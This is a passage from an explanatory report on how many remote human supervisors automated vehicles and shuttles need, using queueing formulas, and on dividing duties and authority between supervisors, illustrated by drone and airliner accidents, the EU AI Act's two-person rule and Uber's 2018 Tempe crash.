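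They also estimated how many vehicles one supervisor could cover. If every merge takes a minute and a highway trip lasts 18 minutes, one person could in theory supervise 18 vehicles, provided the merges come one after another without gaps or delays. This is an offered load of 1. If the merges came at random, the supervisor would already be busy when about half of them began. A team of 20 could cover about 216 vehicles, or about 11 each, and still serve 99% of merges.

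*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) replaces assumed arrival rates with real traffic, reconstructed for Wednesday 1 August 2018 on the interstates of Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. Hickert, Yan and Wu took that day's counts from roadside detectors, worked out routes that would produce them, and simulated the vehicles second by second through 1,097 merge points.

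In the simulation, a merging automated vehicle needed a supervisor if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds while accelerating as hard as possible. Once a supervisor started on a merge, they stayed until the vehicle no longer needed them. The number of supervisors for the day was the largest number of vehicles that needed one at the same second.

In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of vehicles automated and none of them communicating with each other, 32 supervisors were needed at the peak and 8.1 on average. One supervisor per automated vehicle would have taken 5,067 people at the peak. Nearly all of this reduction comes from supervising only merges. Supervising every merge, even onto an empty road, would have taken 38 supervisors at the peak. Restricting supervision to possible conflicts lowered the peak to 32, and it fell to 25 when vehicles shared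 their plans and made room for each other.

A team sized for the daily average of 8.1 simultaneous requests would be too small in the afternoon, when the load in Los Angeles rose sharply. Random variation around a steady load of 8.1 would almost never produce 32 requests at once, so the difference comes mainly from changes in load through the day. A team of 32 on duty all day would be busy about a quarter of the time.

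Hickert and colleagues also compared a separate team in each county with one team for all three. Pooling saved supervisors, and saved more of them as the required reliability rose. The loss formula gives the same pattern with the simulation's average loads for cooperating vehicles, which were 5.8, 4.9 and 7.0:

| Requests that must find somebody free | Three separate teams | One pooled team | People saved |
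|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 63 | 41 | 22 |

Rush hour would need more people in both columns.

These calculations use the offered load because the 2024 paper defines its service parameter, μ, in two ways. In the loss formula, μ is the rate at which a supervisor finishes requests, but Hickert and colleagues later calculate it as the average time per request. Dividing the arrival rate by that time, instead of multiplying, gives the wrong load. This error can't affect the counts of 32 and 5,067, which don't use the formula, but it could affect the paper's estimates of long-run reliability if it was made in calculating them.

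Both papers also require requests to arrive more slowly than one supervisor can finish them. A load of 8.1 would violate that condition, but the loss formula doesn't need it. Hickert and colleagues point out that their assumed distribution of handling times allows some implausibly short ones. This doesn't matter for the loss formula, which gives the same answer for any distribution with the same average.

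### What the count of 32 leaves out

The simulation counts how many supervisors must be available and assumes that they succeed. If each of the 32 supervisors missed 10% of the conflicts they supervised, hiring more people to work alone would not lower that rate.

It also leaves out breaks and the time between tasks, which Hickert and colleagues leave to future work. If each supervisor rested for 20 minutes after every hour of work, keeping 32 posts filled would take 43 people on shift, with perfectly staggered breaks.

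A more serious omission is the time a supervisor needs to understand the scene, since the simulated task lasts only as long as the conflict. If a typical conflict lasted 10 seconds and a supervisor needed another 10 to take in the scene, the average load would double to 16.2. The study justifies the five-second warning partly with a review in which more than 80% of 520 average takeover times were below five seconds. But those times were for people taking over from an automated system, not for a pool of remote supervisors who may never have seen the road. The study also cites the robotaxi company Cruise, which answered 98% of its remote assistance sessions within three seconds, but that figure doesn't include the further time needed to understand the problem.

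Finally, one ordinary Wednesday includes rush hours but no blizzard, network fault or large accident. The loss formula assumes that a request from one vehicle doesn't make a request from another more likely, but it does when several vehicles meet the same obstacle.

The strongest result in the two papers comes from having vehicles cooperate to prevent the need for supervision. In the 2021 calculations with 30% of vehicles automated, cooperation let the same team cover 99.9999% of the merges that needed supervision, up from just over 90%. Hickert and colleagues conclude that prevention is more powerful than adding supervisors.

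The hospitals would also gain, but less. If better software removed a quarter of their requests, the load would fall to 3, and eight people would leave 0.8% unserved. With the current software, adding one supervisor would leave 1.3% unserved, and adding two would leave 0.5%. Better software would also prevent the errors people make on the removed requests. Out of every 100 original requests, misses would fall from 12.7 to about 8, while no number of extra supervisors working alone could bring them below 10. This works only if the shuttles handle the removed requests correctly, since the load would fall just as much if they simply stopped asking for help.

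### Vehicles that can stop and wait

A shuttle that has pulled in safely doesn't lose its chance of help when everyone is busy. It joins a queue. Erlang's waiting formula, known as Erlang C, gives the share of requests that have to wait. If B is the unserved share from the loss formula:

share that waits = k × B / (k − a × (1 − B))

Those that wait spend, on average, the mean handling time divided by (k − a) in the queue. Unlike the loss formula, this one depends on how handling times vary. It also requires the load to be smaller than the number of people, since otherwise the queue grows without limit.

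| Team | Load | Unserved if requests can't wait | Wait if they can | Average wait of those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | 2 | 9.5% | 17.4% | 60 seconds |
| 8 people | 4 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 30 seconds |
| 4 pairs | 4 | 31.1% | Queue keeps growing | No limit |
| 5 pairs | 4 | 19.9% | 55.4% | 120 seconds |

More requests wait in the queue than would go unserved without a queue, because each queued request takes up a supervisor's time later. With eight supervisors, the delays are still manageable. About one shuttle in 17 waits, typically for half a minute, and every shuttle gets an answer.

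Four pairs leave almost a third of requests unserved if vehicles can't wait, and fall further and further behind if vehicles can wait. Two-person checks therefore need more staff than you would estimate from the average workload, even for a decision with no deadline.

The choice of model depends on where the vehicle stops, because a shuttle in a lay-by can wait, while one across the ambulance entrance can't. *Human in the Loop Automation* (2025) makes the same distinction between passengers of a ride-hailing service with fewer remote drivers than cars. According to the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Could remote drivers be the future of ride-hailing?*, the paper models both impatient customers, who leave if they can't have a car and driver at once, and patient ones, who wait.

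*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) sets out that model in full. In it, the time a driver spends on each customer also varies with the state of the system, because the driver must bring the car to the passenger before the trip, and this takes longer when the nearest free car is farther away. An operator of such a service therefore can't treat the offered load as fixed when it changes the size of its fleet.

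Remote driving takes far more of a supervisor's time than giving advice, because the supervisor is busy for as long as the vehicle moves. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models trucks that can wait for a remote driver. With 0.6 drivers per truck, delays almost disappeared. With 0.5, the average wait stayed below 20 minutes. With 0.45, the trucks could still complete more than 95% of their distance within the original schedule if an average wait of 10 to 15 minutes was acceptable. Even when trucks could wait, then, they needed about one remote driver for every two trucks. Drivers could be shared because trucks spend some of their time standing still.

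The loss formula assumes that an unserved request disappears, but a shuttle that gets no answer will probably ask again. With eight supervisors and a load of 4, the effect is small. If every unserved shuttle kept asking, the load would rise to about 4.15. In a busier system, repeat requests can make the estimate far too low. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models call centres for food benefits in the United States, where people who give up often call back. A standard staffing formula that assumes they never do recommended up to 84% fewer staff than a model that counts their return. A fleet's log should therefore show which requests are repeats.

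### When many vehicles ask together

If heavy rain triples the hospitals' joint load from 4 to 12, the same eight people leave 42% of requests unserved. Two separate teams of four would leave 47% unserved. Pooling helps little at that load because neither hospital has anyone to lend when everyone at both is busy.

Using Erlang's waiting formula, Goodall (2020) estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if it were automated and each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) compares that number with the demand from a single emergency in Boston, where about 147,000 vehicles are on the road at any moment. If a travel ban or a jammed signal left all of them in need of remote drivers, the national pool of operators would be too small to serve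 them.

The real shortage would be worse, because operators work in shifts and are not all on duty together. Its size also depends heavily on the kind of help needed. With every operator available, they could clear Boston in about 40 minutes if each vehicle needed only five minutes of advice, but not if each needed somebody to drive it home. Smaller events produce the same effect, as when a power cut in San Francisco stopped many automated vehicles at once.

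Requests that arrive in batches need more staff than the same number spread out. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a system in which a vehicle that foresees trouble creates a batch of tasks by sending simulated versions of the next few moments to many operators, who each suggest what it should do. Treating batches of ten as ten times as many separate requests gives the right average load but always too few people.

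In Daw and colleagues' approximation, when tasks arrive in batches of n and the total load is a, the number of tasks in progress has an average of a and a variance of a × (n + 1) / 2. At a load of 40, keeping the chance of being overwhelmed near 1% takes about 55 people if tasks arrive separately and about 75 if they arrive in batches of ten. This is a rough guide, and they warn that it may fail when requests are rare. They also found that doubling the size of large batches doubles the staff required, while doubling the number of batches less than doubles it. On their figures, Los Angeles had about 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but needed only 1.8 times as many operators.

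Some of the tasks in a batch can be deliberate duplicates. Daw and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving the same task to several people made the combined answer more accurate. The best answers often came from the people who took longest, so a system that acts on the first reply would lose much of the benefit of duplication.

### How much reserve to keep

The two hospitals would need 18 people, ten more than on a normal day, to leave no more than 3% of requests unserved at a load of 12. Few hospitals would pay ten extra people to be idle except when it rains. Standby staff do other work until the load rises, so their value depends on how quickly they can join.

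In the rain, six requests arrive each minute. If the reserve needs ten minutes to reach its desks, about 25 requests will go unserved before it arrives. The delay does less harm if shuttles can wait. The eight people on duty finish four requests a minute, so the queue grows by two a minute and reaches about 20 when the reserve arrives. The combined team of eighteen then clears it in about seven minutes. Without a reserve, half an hour of rain leaves a queue of about 60, and the last shuttle in it waits 15 minutes. The team then needs another half hour of normal demand to catch up.

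Office staff whose paperwork can wait are a better reserve than the people who answer passengers' calls, provided they have practised recently enough to take a request straight away. The call staff shouldn't be the reserve because when rain makes one necessary, it will keep them busy too.

*Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (Ramesh and Thomas, 2026) examines reserves of spare drones, where the same arithmetic applies. Drones on similar routes run out of battery at about the same time, so requests for replacements come in waves. Ramesh and Thomas used Erlang's loss formula to choose a number of spares that should leave only 1% of requests unserved. In the hardest case, 69.9% of simulated missions finished without a shortage.

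A mission fails if any one of its replacements fails, so a 1% failure rate per request means a higher failure rate for missions that need several replacements. The same problem affects the hospitals. If 3.0% of requests go unserved, independently of one another, the chance of getting through 30 requests without a failure is only about 40%. Requests also clustered, which made matters worse, and 95% of the shortages occurred in the busiest tenth of five-minute periods.

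Their alternative plans for every active drone to need replacing at once. For m active drones, and R the time a drone takes to recover divided by the time it can fly:

spares = m × (R rounded up to a whole number + 1)

In the hardest case, this added only four drones to the number from the loss formula and raised the success rate to 99.8%. The simulation had unlimited chargers, so the result shows the effect of having enough spare drones when nothing else runs short.

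Supervisors shouldn't all rest at the same time. For eight posts with a 20-minute break after each hour, the rule would call for 16 relief staff, but three are enough if the breaks are staggered. Breaks can be scheduled this way, whereas no one can choose when a drone's battery runs down.

MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025) lists staffing ratios, incident response and operational resilience as separate elements of an operations centre for automated vehicles. Keeping them separate avoids the common error of treating a ratio of vehicles to people as if it also determined what happens in an emergency.

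Idle time can give a team the capacity to handle work when it arrives. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated a hospital where porters and delivery robots share the work. The schedule chosen to meet the targets for late deliveries used 136 staffed hours a day, and staff were busy only 47% of the time. None of the schedules tested with 128 hours met the targets.

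Adding robots to that hospital did not free the staff, who had to load each robot, receive its delivery, clean it and sometimes rescue it. Adjusted for hospital size, this support took about 29 minutes a day with one robot and between 96 and 100 minutes with four. Every fleet tested had more late deliveries than people working without robots, and the increase was larger for urgent deliveries than for the rest. With two robots, the share of late deliveries rose by 0.37 percentage points overall and by 0.82 points for urgent ones. These are small changes in a simulation, but they came from queues for human help even though staff were idle more than half the time.

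### Keeping somebody free for urgent requests

A priority rule can protect the vehicles that can't wait without adding supervisors. Suppose a quarter of the requests are urgent, and the team takes a routine request only if at least three people are free, which leaves two for urgent requests. With eight people and a load of 4, the share of urgent requests that arrive when nobody is free falls from 3.0% to 0.2%, but the team turns away or postpones 13.3% of routine requests.

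The rule helps even more in the rain. At a load of 12, it cuts the share of urgent requests that go unserved from 42% to 6.7%. But two thirds of routine requests have to go elsewhere or come back later, and if they come back while it is still raining, the team has to keep turning them away.

All this depends on a person or software correctly identifying which requests are urgent. A shuttle that has stopped in front of an ambulance may report only that it has stopped. *FleetAgent* (2026) addresses this problem with an assistant that uses short messages from each vehicle to identify which ones are likely to need an operator, and quickly explains the situation. If such a system ranks a dangerous vehicle as routine, the priority rule makes the delay worse, because the vehicle has to wait even while operators reserved for urgent requests are free.

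A supervisor might also take a second request before finishing the first. In the roadworks experiment, Colley and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one, and concluded that handling several at once is feasible within limits. They stress that the participants were alert and refreshed. A team could treat overlapping requests as a small extra reserve for stationary shuttles, but should not count each supervisor as two people in its normal staffing.

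### Where pooling stops paying

The gain from pooling depends on everyone in the team being able to handle every vehicle equally well. Hickert and colleagues chose adjacent counties partly because their traffic laws, driving habits and road conditions are similar. Two hospitals may differ more than two adjacent counties do. A supervisor who knows that one hospital's north gate closes at six will answer a question about the gate faster than a colleague who has never seen it.

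If supervisors handle requests from unfamiliar sites more slowly, the offered load rises. Eight pooled supervisors do no better than two separate teams of four once this raises the load from 4 to about 5.5, which means the average request takes 38% longer. If half the requests go to someone who doesn't know the site, those requests would have to take about 75% longer to cancel the gain from pooling. That seems unlikely for a simple question about a parked van, but quite possible for a complicated junction.

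Errors can cancel the benefit of pooling sooner. Suppose people miss 10% of requests from their own site but 20% from the other. Counting requests that arrive when nobody is free, a pooled team whose members handle both sites equally would miss 17.6% of all requests, and separate teams would miss 18.6%. Pooling would then lose almost all its benefit, even if nobody slowed down.

Pooling also spreads one hospital's overload to the other. If roadworks triple the load at the first hospital alone, its separate team of four leaves 47% of requests unserved, while the second hospital's team still leaves 9.5%. A pooled team leaves 24% unserved at both hospitals. Fewer requests go unserved in total, but the second hospital's unserved share more than doubles.

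The hospitals could keep most of the benefit by sending each request to a supervisor who knows the site and using the other team only when all of them are busy. Each team could also refuse outside requests when it has only one or two people free. Supervisors would need enough practice at the other site to be useful, and quiet days are the most convenient time for it.

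## Dividing duties and authority between supervisors

A pooled team makes good use of free supervisors, but it is less obvious who is handling each shuttle. If one of the hospital's shuttles stops behind a parked van at the north gate, for example, overlapping duties can go wrong in four ways.

A shuttle may be left waiting because each supervisor expects the other to answer its alert. Ruth leaves it to Owen because he usually handles the north gate, while Owen leaves it to Ruth because she answered the last request.

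Both supervisors may open the same request and spend a minute studying the same camera view while nobody watches the shuttles that are still moving.

Two supervisors may give conflicting commands. For example, Ruth tells the shuttle to pass a van on the left while Owen tells it to pass on the right. Or Owen stops the shuttle for a cyclist, and Ruth, who thinks it has stalled, starts it again.

One person's two duties may also peak at the same time. If Ruth is also answering the intercom that day, then when the shuttle stops and needs her advice, passengers will start calling to ask why they have stopped.

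If the hospital tells everyone to respond to every alert, fewer alerts go unanswered, but more people respond to the same one. Telling people to leave any alert a colleague might be handling reduces this duplication but leaves more alerts unanswered. Assigning each alert to one named person reduces both problems.

### How often two duties clash

Suppose advising shuttles and answering passengers each require Ruth's attention 30% of the time. If the two duties arise independently, they overlap 9% of the time (30% × 30%), or about 43 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If the same events always trigger both, they overlap 30% of the time, or nearly two and a half hours.

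Most real pairs of duties fall in between. Suppose it rains for a tenth of the shift, both duties need attention throughout the rain, and their demands are unrelated in dry weather. For each duty to need attention 30% of the time overall, it must need attention 22.2% of the time in dry weather. Both duties then need attention at once for 10% + 90% × 22.2% × 22.2%, or 14.4%, of the shift.

For two duties that each need attention a share a of the time:

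share of time they clash = a² + r × a × (1 − a)

Here r is the correlation between the demands of the two duties, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always peak together. The equation has the same form as the dependence equation for two people who miss the same events. If the duties need different amounts of attention, the clash cannot exceed the smaller share.

| How the duties are related | Both need Ruth | Neither needs Ruth |
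|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 40% |
| Unrelated | 9% | 49% |
| Rain drives part of both | 14.4% | 54.4% |
| The same events drive both | 30% | 70% |

The two duties add up to 60% of Ruth's time in every row, but the last column shows that the more they overlap, the more idle time she has. A manager who looks for idle time before combining jobs would therefore prefer the worst combination. A better measure is how long both duties were active at once, which requires a log of start and end times for each.

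A clash between duties does less harm if one of them can wait. An operator can keep a passenger waiting a minute to hear when the shuttle will leave, but not to get help for chest pains.

### The empty second seat near Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a US border-patrol drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot switched from one control station to another. A second person could probably have prevented the crash, and several people arguably had that role. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s investigation report, *Brief of Accident* (2007), describes the sequence of events.

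The pilot of the Predator B drone sat in a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles. He flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the drone's camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, he could transfer control to the agent's console.

The same lever had different functions on the two consoles. Its middle position shut off the engine's fuel on the console used to fly the drone, but locked the camera's iris on the console used to work the camera, where the lever was usually in that position. A pilot who changed consoles therefore had to push the lever forward before transferring control, and the checklist included this step.

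Soon after this pilot began his second turn of the night at 3 a.m., his console froze. The agent moved out of the way and left the station. The pilot, who later said he was in a hurry, skipped the checklist and transferred control at 03:32:57. The lever was in the middle position, so the engine stopped. A warning appeared four seconds later, but the pilot saw only that the drone was losing height and didn't know why. He cut the radio link, expecting the drone to climb and fly its programmed route for lost contact. Without an engine it could only descend, and it hit a hillside about 10 nautical miles from Nogales airport, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

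The checklist called for pilots in both seats during a transfer. Under the border agency's own procedures, an avionics technician was to take the second seat and help with the checklist. He was in the station and twice advised the pilot to switch consoles, but he was also going back to his own workstation to record what had failed, and he never took the seat. Both duties arose at once because the console froze, as in the bottom row of the clash table.

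The agency had also approved this pilot to fly only when an instructor was in the station. The instructor was in a building across the ramp, and the pilot called him on a mobile phone. When he arrived, he looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the drone was out of radio range. The station had lost all data from it about two minutes after the engine warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, says the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Had the instructor been in the room, he would have had about two minutes to notice the lever.

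The backup console was also poorly suited to taking over control. Its main display didn't normally show engine data, because camera operators don't need it. The station used one tone for every fault, and the technician thought it signalled the loss of a satellite link. Before take-off, maintenance staff had cleared an earlier freeze by swapping the two consoles' main processor cards. The NTSB notes that this may have moved the fault to the backup. The station's log listed 16 freezes since December. The agency and its contractor had come to treat them as routine, partly because they could always restart the system or switch consoles.

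Outside the station, air traffic controllers regarded the loss of contact as an emergency, but neither they nor the pilot declared one, so nobody triggered the wider warnings to other aircraft. The NTSB asked the agency to meet controllers regularly and agree on who does what in standard and nonstandard operations. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) records a related request for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to apply the established emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to drones.

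The NTSB also recommended that a backup pilot, or someone who provides equivalent safety, be "readily available" during flights. That wording is too loose for this accident, because an instructor across the ramp might count as readily available. A useful rule would specify where the backup pilot must sit and when. RecallCheck's *GENERAL ATOMICS MQ-9* describes a later crew at the same agency that came closer to this. A qualified pilot served as duty officer, and sensor operators helped the pilots with checklists in ways the crew had agreed at a preflight briefing.

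Equipment can remove the need for some of this help. After the crash, somebody proposed that the station should block a transfer while the lever positions did not match, though the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge the change. The lever had already caused the same kind of engine loss in 2004 on a similar US Coast Guard drone, whose crew restarted the engine. A lock that works every time protects against a known mistake better than a colleague who may be busy, but the colleague is still useful for mistakes that no lock has been built to prevent.

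### Whose command prevails

Airliners have needed rules for conflicting commands since they first had two sets of controls. On an Airbus A320, each pilot has a sidestick, a small control stick beside the seat, and cannot feel the other pilot's stick move. The final report on AirAsia flight QZ8501 by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation body, describes how the aircraft combines the two pilots' inputs.

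The aircraft responds to whichever stick a pilot moves. If both pilots move their sticks, it adds the two signals, up to the most that one stick can command. For example, if one pilot pulls back 90% of the way and the other pushes forward 30%, the aircraft receives a 60% pull, which neither pilot commanded. Lights and a voice saying "dual input" are meant to warn them. Either pilot can disable the other stick by holding down a takeover button, and after about 40 seconds the stick stays disabled even when the pilot releases the button. If both pilots press their buttons, the last to press has priority. Briefly pressing either button reactivates a disabled stick.

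In December 2014 these arrangements failed on flight QZ8501. The autopilot disconnected after an interruption to two flight computers, and the aircraft rolled sharply. The co-pilot pulled back almost fully while the captain pushed forward slightly, so their combined input still raised the nose. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. The pilots never heard the "dual input" warning because the stall warning took precedence. The captain repeatedly gave the contradictory order "pull down", and the co-pilot mostly responded by pulling harder.

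ALPA Japan, a pilots' association, reports that the captain pressed his takeover button twice, first for two seconds and later for five. The airline's procedure required him to say "I have control" and the co-pilot to answer "you have control". According to Tourism Observer (2016), he took his stick without telling the co-pilot. A clear takeover early on might have saved the aircraft. But KNKT also found that the crew had never trained for this kind of stall, so uncertainty about who had control was only part of the cause.

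Linking the two sets of controls, so that each pilot can feel the other's actions, doesn't reliably stop both from flying at once. *Dual inputs*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes three cases on aircraft with conventional linked controls. On an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris in 2022, both pilots worked the controls for 53 seconds. On an ATR 72 in French Polynesia the same year, both kept working the controls even after the captain announced that he was taking over. On another ATR 72, near Sydney in 2014, the captain took the controls without announcing it, and the pilots' opposing inputs damaged the tail and injured a cabin attendant. In all three cases, a captain who had been monitoring reacted by instinct to what he saw as immediate danger. BEA calls the spoken takeover fragile under such stress.

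Air France searched its flight data and found about 0.4 dual inputs per 1,000 flights on its 777s in 2022, compared with 0.44 on its Airbus fleet, which has the spoken warning. Most of the 777 events were brief corrections at take-off or landing. The figures come from one airline and don't measure whether the warning shortens a conflict, but they give no sign that it prevents one. BEA credits the warning with prompting crews to report dual inputs afterwards.

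Aircraft also differ in how they handle simultaneous commands from two pilots. The 777 averages them. On an ATR, strong opposing forces disconnect the controls, and each pilot then moves the elevator on his own side of the tail. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) for sidesticks on two Bombardier business jets required that either pilot be able to override the other safely and that the crew be told clearly which stick was active, but did not specify which pilot should have priority.

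Adding or averaging the supervisors' steering inputs would be a mistake for the shuttle, because if Ruth steers left of the van and Owen steers right, the average steers into the van. The hospital can use a simpler rule because its supervisors mostly choose between stopping and going. Anyone's stop command overrides anyone's go command, and only the named holder of a shuttle can start it again. A second person who tries to send a route gets a message with the holder's name. This is the "either may stop" rule, so it causes extra false stops, and it needs an exception for places where stopping is dangerous, such as the ambulance entrance.

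Even a correct takeover can disrupt a procedure. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* describes a captain who instinctively moved his stick as the first officer broke off a landing. The captain then pressed the takeover button and announced that he had control, and the first officer switched to monitoring. The change interrupted their procedure, and they retracted the first stage of flap after the landing gear instead of before it, though no harm followed. A person who takes over should therefore ask which step comes next.

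### Writing the allocation down

The hospital can turn these lessons into a procedure for each group of shuttles:

1. List the duties in normal service, in a degraded state (a shuttle has stopped, or a supervisor is away) and in an emergency. New duties appear in each state, and some old ones disappear.
2. Name one holder and one backup for each duty in each state.
3. Choose an observable event that triggers each takeover.
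4. Decide whose command prevails if two people give different ones.
5. Fix the words of a handover, and what the new holder must check.
6. List the duties that one person may never combine.

In this example, Ruth watches shuttles 1 and 2, and Owen watches shuttles 3 and 4. Farid answers passengers. Nadia leads the shift and is not assigned a shuttle. Tom does office work next door and needs two minutes to join. In the table, each backup's name is in brackets.

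| Duty | Normal service | Shuttle 2 stops and asks for advice | Shuttle 2 hits somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch shuttle 1 | Ruth (Nadia) | Nadia (Owen) | Owen checks that it has parked (Tom) |
| Watch shuttles 3 and 4 | Owen (Nadia) | Owen (Nadia) | Owen checks that they have parked (Tom) |
| Deal with shuttle 2 | Ruth (Nadia) | Ruth (Tom) | Ruth (Tom) |
| Answer passengers | Farid (switchboard) | Farid (switchboard) | Farid (switchboard) |
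| Call for medical help | | | Nadia (switchboard) |

Nadia backs up both Ruth and Owen in normal service, which works if only one of them is away. If both are away, two shuttles park. When shuttle 2 sends a request for advice, Nadia takes over shuttle 1 before Ruth opens the request, so Ruth doesn't have to divide her attention between them. Tom can back Ruth up because a shuttle that has stopped safely can wait two minutes.

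An accident would occupy everyone in the room. Tom would arrive too late to watch the moving shuttles, and anyone else would have to drop another urgent duty to do it. Removing a duty for a few minutes is often easier than finding a second person for it, so the hospital needs the other three shuttles to pull in by themselves when anyone presses the emergency button.

A trigger has to be something everyone can see. "When Ruth is overloaded" is a poor trigger because Ruth may be the last to notice. "When a shuttle asks for advice" works, as does "when Ruth hasn't answered a prompt within five seconds". Neither would be quick enough for the moved cones, so anyone is allowed to stop a shuttle at any time without taking over.

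For the handover, the hospital can borrow the pilots' exchange and add the name of the shuttle. Nadia says she has shuttle 1. Ruth answers that Nadia has shuttle 1 and mentions anything unfinished, such as a speed limit she has set near the roadworks. Nadia repeats the speed limit, and the display then names her as the holder. Until then Ruth remains the holder and both watch, because a few seconds of duplication are better than a gap. If Ruth doesn't answer, Nadia takes the shuttle anyway and tells everyone in the room.

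Settings deserve particular care because people easily inherit them without noticing. On the Predator flight, an earlier pilot had entered 9,000 feet as the height for the lost-contact route, although the procedure called for 15,000. The accident pilot recalled a normal 3 a.m. briefing in which nothing had changed. The setting made little difference with the engine stopped, but it could have mattered on another night. The accident pilot's training forms listed handover procedures, on the ground and in the air, among the events he had not completed.

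Different people should handle the duties in three cases. One person shouldn't watch moving shuttles while driving or advising another shuttle, because both jobs may need a response within seconds. Nobody should check their own decision. Whoever is dealing with the shuttle in an accident shouldn't also lead the response, because the accident creates work for both jobs at once. Unrelated duties are safer to combine if at least one can wait, and air traffic control units combine positions when traffic is light. When duties are combined, the written plan should specify what event will separate them again and who will take the second job.

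### The same duty or a different one

The plan must also specify whether the backup has the same duties as the first supervisor. If both have identical duties, displays and training, either can replace the other at once, but they are also likely to miss the same things. Giving the backup different duties makes the backup's misses less dependent on the first supervisor's, but the backup may perform those duties less well or be slower to take over.

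Under the nuclear industry's equations, if two identical watchers each miss 10% of events and have high dependence, 5.5% of events are missed by both. Suppose Owen instead gets a map with readings from the shuttle's distance sensors. It shows him less, so he misses 20% of events by himself, but his dependence on Ruth drops to low. Both now miss 10% × (1 + 19 × 0.2) / 20, or 2.4% of events, which is less than half the earlier figure. On these assumptions, Owen could miss up to 53% by himself before the pair did no better than identical watchers.

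The advantage shrinks if Owen often has to stand in for Ruth. When she is away, he misses 20% with his own display, against 10% with a copy of hers. The different display stops being worthwhile once Ruth is away about 24% of the time. The levels of dependence are guesses, as before, so the hospital should use this figure to think through the choice and collect its own data before relying on it.

| What Owen does differently | What it may catch | What it gives up |
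|---|---|---|
| Uses another display | A blind spot or a fault in Ruth's camera view | Some detail, and speed in taking over from her |
| Answers another question, such as whether the shuttle is on its planned route | A mistake that looks normal on camera, such as following the moved cones | A second opinion on Ruth's question |
| Gives his view before any discussion | An error that Ruth's opinion would have led him to share | Time, and facts that only she knows |

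The Predator pilot moved to a second console that was set up for another job, which shows how a backup with a different display can fail. The hospital could let Owen keep his map while he is the backup and have his screen switch to Ruth's layout when he takes over her shuttle. He would need practice with both displays.

Giving Owen a different question from Ruth's works particularly well in the case of the moved cones. Ruth may see the shuttle driving neatly between the cones and conclude that all is well. If Owen only has to check whether the shuttle has left its planned route, he doesn't need to understand the cones. Software could also check this, and it probably should if the check is a simple comparison with a map.

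An independent second view works only when the shuttle can wait, and then it has little downside. In Cymek's experiment, hiding the first answer also helped second checkers keep up their effort. Once both answers are in, Ruth and Owen should talk, because one of them may know something the other doesn't, such as that the gate closes at six.

### A two-person rule in European law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires confirmation by two people, but only for high-risk remote biometric identification systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that these systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission's example is a system that compares a picture from a security camera with an indexed collection of pictures. The Commission excludes cameras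 at stadium entrances that people actively step in front of, and systems that only verify a person's identity.

Under the wording that Blue Note Logic reproduces, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate.

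The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as this one (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14(5) does not cover watching a shuttle. But it would probably apply if the hospital used the shuttles' cameras to find a missing patient by his face, and two people would then have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

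The article requires both people to confirm a match, so it works like the rule that both supervisors must agree before a shuttle stops. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 5% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, together they accept 0.25% of false matches and reject 9.75% of true ones. With high dependence, they accept 2.6% of false matches, about ten times as many, and reject 7.4% of true ones.

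The word "separately" suggests some independence, but paragraph 5 doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, whether both may rely on the same blurred picture, or whether one may be the other's manager. The requirement of authority does at least imply that each must be free to reject a match. A lookalike who fools the first checker could easily fool a second who sees the same two photographs. An organisation that wants more than formal compliance should hide the first answer from the second checker, provide a different image where one exists, and record how often the two disagree. If they never disagree over several hundred matches, either the system is very good or the second checker has stopped looking. Adding a few deliberately false matches would help distinguish between these explanations.

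## What happened with supervisors of self-driving vehicles

In 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the two people did before the change and what the one remaining person did during the trip that ended in the crash.

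### Two people in the car, then one

The first operator sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The second sat beside the driver with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unusual events, which Uber called tagging. During September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had fitted a tablet that made tagging simpler, and it told investigators that using one operator allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors's affiliate Cruise, used two operators. On paper, Uber had removed a note-taker, because nobody had formally told the second operator to back up the driver.

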